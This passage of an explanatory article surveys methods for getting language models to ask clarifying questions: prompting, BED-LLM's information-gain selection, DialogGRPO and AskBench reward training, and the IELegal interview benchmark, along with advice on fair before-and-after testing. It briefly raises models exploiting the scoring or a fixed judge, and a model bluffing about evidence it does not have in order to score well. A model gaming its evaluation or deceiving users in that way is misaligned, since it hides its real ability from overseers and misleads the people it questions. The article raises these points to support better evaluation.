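With that prompt, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions in response to 38.4% of requests with an unclear aim, up from 1.6%. It asked slightly more often, 42.8% of the time, when the request was already complete.

The prompted model's questions weren't very good. On the vaguest requests, they obtained an average of 0.38 hidden facts each, almost the same as the 0.37 without the prompt. The 0.37 figure comes from only five conversations, because the unprompted model hardly ever asked. The prompt still improved the final answers, whose coverage rose from 0.38 to 0.50, because even mediocre questions reveal some facts. A team that tested only vague requests might have adopted the prompt without noticing that it would annoy many other users.

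A more detailed prompt had mixed results on AskBench, Zhao and colleagues' set of exam-style questions with facts removed. The prompt told Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, to take an expert's perspective and ask for missing key information before giving advice. The share of answers given after the model had obtained every required point rose from 21% to 50%, and accuracy rose from 33% to 49%, but neither figure improved on the maths problems. Prompts can clearly help, as they did in King and Flanigan's coding tests, but their effect on one kind of task doesn't reliably predict their effect on another.

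### Choosing the most informative question

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, leave the model unchanged and have a program choose its questions by expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that a question should bring. In a game of twenty questions about famous people, the program repeats five steps:

1. The model lists people who fit the answers so far. It then checks each name against every earlier answer, and the program discards those that don't fit.
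2. The model proposes questions that would divide the remaining names.
3. For each question and each name, the model gives the probability of a yes, and the program calculates the expected gain.
4. The program asks the question with the highest gain.
5. It adds the reply to the record and returns to the first step.

Suppose the model already knows that the person is a man born in the twentieth century. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the calculation with these figures, where the gain is the first number minus the second.

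| Question | Uncertainty about the reply | Uncertainty left if the person were known | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

Like the question about the car in the rent grant, the one about metal has an unpredictable reply that reveals almost nothing.

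BED-LLM raised the average success rate across six models and three kinds of target from 30% to 71%. Its advantage came from the calculation it uses to choose questions as well as from the list of good questions. GPT-4o identified 45% of the celebrities with a plain prompt, 50% when it chose from the same kind of list by its own judgment, and 86% with BED-LLM.

The first step is just as important. Without the check against earlier answers, GPT-4o identified 25% of the animals, compared with 45% using a plain prompt. Models also tend to name the same few candidates. In an example from Rainforth, 200 requests for someone known for the arts but not for science produced only six different names, and 93 of the replies were Vincent van Gogh. BED-LLM therefore asks for varied names in batches and gives each remaining name equal weight.

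For the rent grant, the program could list imaginary tenants instead of celebrities. It would have to measure uncertainty about the verdict, not about which tenant the user is, because otherwise a question about the car could rate as highly as one about income. It could stop asking once all the remaining tenants would get the same verdict. The method takes a lot of computation, because 20 tenants and 10 possible questions already require 200 probability estimates before the user sees the first question. It also can't help with a fact that never appears in the model's output, such as an unusual exemption.

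### Rewarding a question for what follows

DialogGRPO, Zhang and colleagues' training method, does most of this work in advance. Each request comes with a complete list of its hidden facts. At each point in a conversation, GLM-5.1, which can see the list, proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers them. The program records which new facts each reply contains and continues the conversation from that reply. If two conversations have revealed the same facts in a different order, the program treats them as being at the same point and explores what follows only once.

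Each question $e$ that obtains at least one new fact then gets the reward

$$R(e)=\alpha\min(|\Delta_e|,\delta_{\max})+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(F_1^{(k)}-\lambda L_k\right).$$

The first part rewards the facts obtained immediately. Their number, $|\Delta_e|$, is capped at $\delta_{\max}$, and $\alpha$ sets the reward for each. The second part is a look-ahead value. The program samples $K$ continuations and averages how well the facts known at the end cover the list ($F_1$), minus a penalty $\lambda$ for each of the $L_k$ further turns. If the conversation ends with this reply, the second part is the coverage alone. A question that obtains nothing new gets the average look-ahead value at that point, minus $\lambda$.

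Suppose a tenant has already reported a low income, and let $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.05$. A question about residence or about the child scores 0.90 if its continuations are worth 0.80 on average. A message that asks about both scores 1.05 if its continuations are worth 0.85. A question about the car, which isn't on the list, scores about 0.77. Training then makes the model more likely to ask the questions that scored better than the others at the same point.

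This works only if the list contains just the facts that would change the answer. If it included the car and savings, training would reward the model as much for asking about them as for asking about the child. Zhang and colleagues' lists include details that wouldn't change the answer, so the method trains a model to reconstruct the user's request more than to find the facts that decide the answer.

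| Qwen3.5-27B | Asks when the aim is unclear | Asks when most details are missing too | Asks when the request is complete | Facts per question, vaguest requests | Coverage, vaguest requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| With the prompt | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Trained to imitate the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% | 0.80 | 0.63 |
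| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Training made the model far more selective than the prompt did. Imitating the highest-scoring conversations was enough to produce most of the improvement, and the last two rows are close enough that chance could explain some of the difference between them. The look-ahead part of the reward seems to matter, since without it coverage on the vaguest requests fell to 0.60, slightly below the result of imitation.

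It is less clear what taught the model not to ask questions when a request is already complete. Zhang and colleagues credit the comparison between questions at the same point in a conversation, but ranking questions against one another can't by itself teach a model to ask none. The imitating model held back nearly as often, so perhaps both learned this from conversations that ended in an answer.

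A small Llama model also learned to ask questions after the same training. It asked them in response to 82.0% of the vaguest requests but obtained only 0.43 facts per question, about half as many as Qwen3.5-27B.

### Rewarding a list of required points

AskBench comes with a simpler reward. A language model removes or blurs facts in a complete question and lists the points that the tested model has to find out. During training, another model decides whether each message is a question or an answer and which points a question covers.

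| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the points | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of the points | 1.0 |
| Gives the right answer on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

For the rent grant, a message about income alone would score 0.8, and one about income, residence and the child would score 1.0. The published rule makes no exception for a model that already has enough information, so it could penalize a model for giving tenant B a verdict as soon as B reports an income of 1,900.

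Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on AskBench from 33.2% to 61.5%, and the share of answers given with every point obtained from 21.4% to 67.9%. Part of the gain in accuracy has nothing to do with asking, however. On complete questions from the same four sources, the model's average score also rose, from about 56% to 74%. The gap between complete questions and conversations narrowed from about 23 points to 13, so better questions may account for only about 10 of the 28 points gained. (This is a rough estimate, because the two sets of scores don't cover exactly the same questions.)

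The jump on complete medical exam questions, from 65.3% to 93.6%, is surprisingly large for such a small model. The judge used in training also graded the tests, so the model might have learned what that judge accepts. Zhao and colleagues checked this for conversations. In a sample of 50, three judges agreed on 96% to 98% of the final verdicts, and a fourth still ranked the trained model above the untrained one. The judges agreed less often, 60% to 80% of the time, on scores for the questions asked along the way.

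The trained model also asked questions more often when it didn't need to. On IN3, an older set of vague and clear tasks, it answered 62.5% of the clear tasks directly, compared with 100% before training. All the published figures for clear tasks are multiples of one eighth, which suggests there were only eight such tasks. A drop is plausible given the reward, but its size is very uncertain.

Imitation worked much less well here than on VagueBench. It raised accuracy on AskBench to only 42.5% and cut the model's score on a set of health conversations from 0.526 to 0.247. A team that trains a model to ask questions should therefore check what else the training changed.

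### Choosing a style of questioning

Some users know a fact but would rather not mention it. In *RPS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 Chinese criminal cases to build IELegal, a benchmark of simulated interviews with defendants. The simulated defendant fully answers questions about favourable and neutral facts but may leave out damaging ones unless the model asks about them directly.

Wang and colleagues don't retrain the language model. They train a small program to choose one of four instructions for it before each question: invite an open account, pin down a specific fact, cross-check details, or confront the defendant about something missing. If $d_t$ is the distance between the facts gathered by turn $t$ and the facts of the case, the reward is the share of the remaining distance that the turn removes:

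$$r_t=\frac{d_{t-1}-d_t}{d_{t-1}}.$$

A question that cuts the distance from 0.8 to 0.6 gets a reward of 0.25, and so does one that cuts it from 0.2 to 0.15. Late questions can therefore still get a good reward when little remains to find out.

By the end of the interviews, the program's choices scored higher than any single style used throughout. They also scored higher than a language model that wrote its own strategy before each turn, and that model did worse than the fixed styles based on legal practice. But the score is the average similarity between each fact the model gathered and the closest fact in the case, so a model that obtained one fact accurately and missed nine could score very well. The results are weak evidence that the program uncovers more of what defendants hide, and they don't show whether anyone would make a better decision with it.

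People also need to check the questions asked in the confrontational style. One of its sample questions refers to surveillance footage that contradicts the client. A model that copies the pattern without having any footage would be bluffing, and it could still score well on an automatic measure of the facts obtained.

### A fair before-and-after test

The old and new versions should be tested on the same cases, which neither the model nor the people who improved it should have seen before. For the rent grant, changing the income limit isn't enough, because a model that has learned to ask about income, residence and children would still pass. Some cases should use a rule that depends on different facts, such as one for a parking permit.

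Suppose a team tests ten prompts, each on its own 200 cases, and the true accuracy is 60% with all of them. The best of the ten will score about 65% on average, purely by luck. The team should therefore choose a prompt using pilot cases, then test only that prompt on new cases. Testing an instruction of similar length that doesn't mention questions, such as "Be careful and accurate", can also help show whether any extra instruction would have improved the results.

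Testing with a different simulated user matters most after training. In Zhang and colleagues' work, GLM-5.1 proposed the training questions and also played the user in the test, under the same rules as in training. Their model may have partly learned how to phrase questions for that user. They acknowledge that the gains are probably an upper limit, since real people give partial answers and change the subject. For the rent grant, another model should play the tenant, with differently worded replies and a different response to "Anything else I should know?" If accuracy rises from 60% to 80% with the training user but only from 60% to 68% with the new one, 12 of the 20 points depended on the training user.

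Zhang and colleagues also tested their trained models on two existing datasets not used in training. AmbigQA contains factual questions, some with several possible meanings, and MultiWOZ contains tasks such as making bookings.

| Model | Asks about ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | Completes the task (MultiWOZ) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 5.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 1.1% | 11.4% |
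| Qwen3.5-27B, DialogGRPO | 16.3% | 24.7% |
| Gemma3-27B, untrained | 1.1% | 15.1% |
| Gemma3-27B, DialogGRPO | 34.4% | 17.8% |

The habit of asking carried over only partly. Qwen3.5-27B asked for clarification on 91.2% of the vaguest requests on VagueBench but only 16.3% of the ambiguous questions here. The two trained models had performed similarly on VagueBench, yet Gemma asked for clarification on about twice as many of the ambiguous questions as Qwen and improved much less at completing tasks. Without this training, GPT-5.4 completed more tasks than either model, so those tasks required more than the ability to ask.

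AmbigQA also shows why a test needs complete requests as controls. The published scores imply that roughly two thirds of each trained model's questions were about ambiguous items and the rest were unnecessary. The test should therefore also give both versions rent-grant openings that need no questions, such as the one from the tenant who mentions an income of 2,400.

Both rounds also need the full-information condition, because training can improve how a model applies the rule. If accuracy rises by 15 points both in conversation and with every fact supplied, the questions probably haven't improved.

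Finally, experts should review a mixed, unlabeled sample of transcripts from both versions. The sample should include cases in which the new version scored better, because it may have exploited the scoring in those cases.
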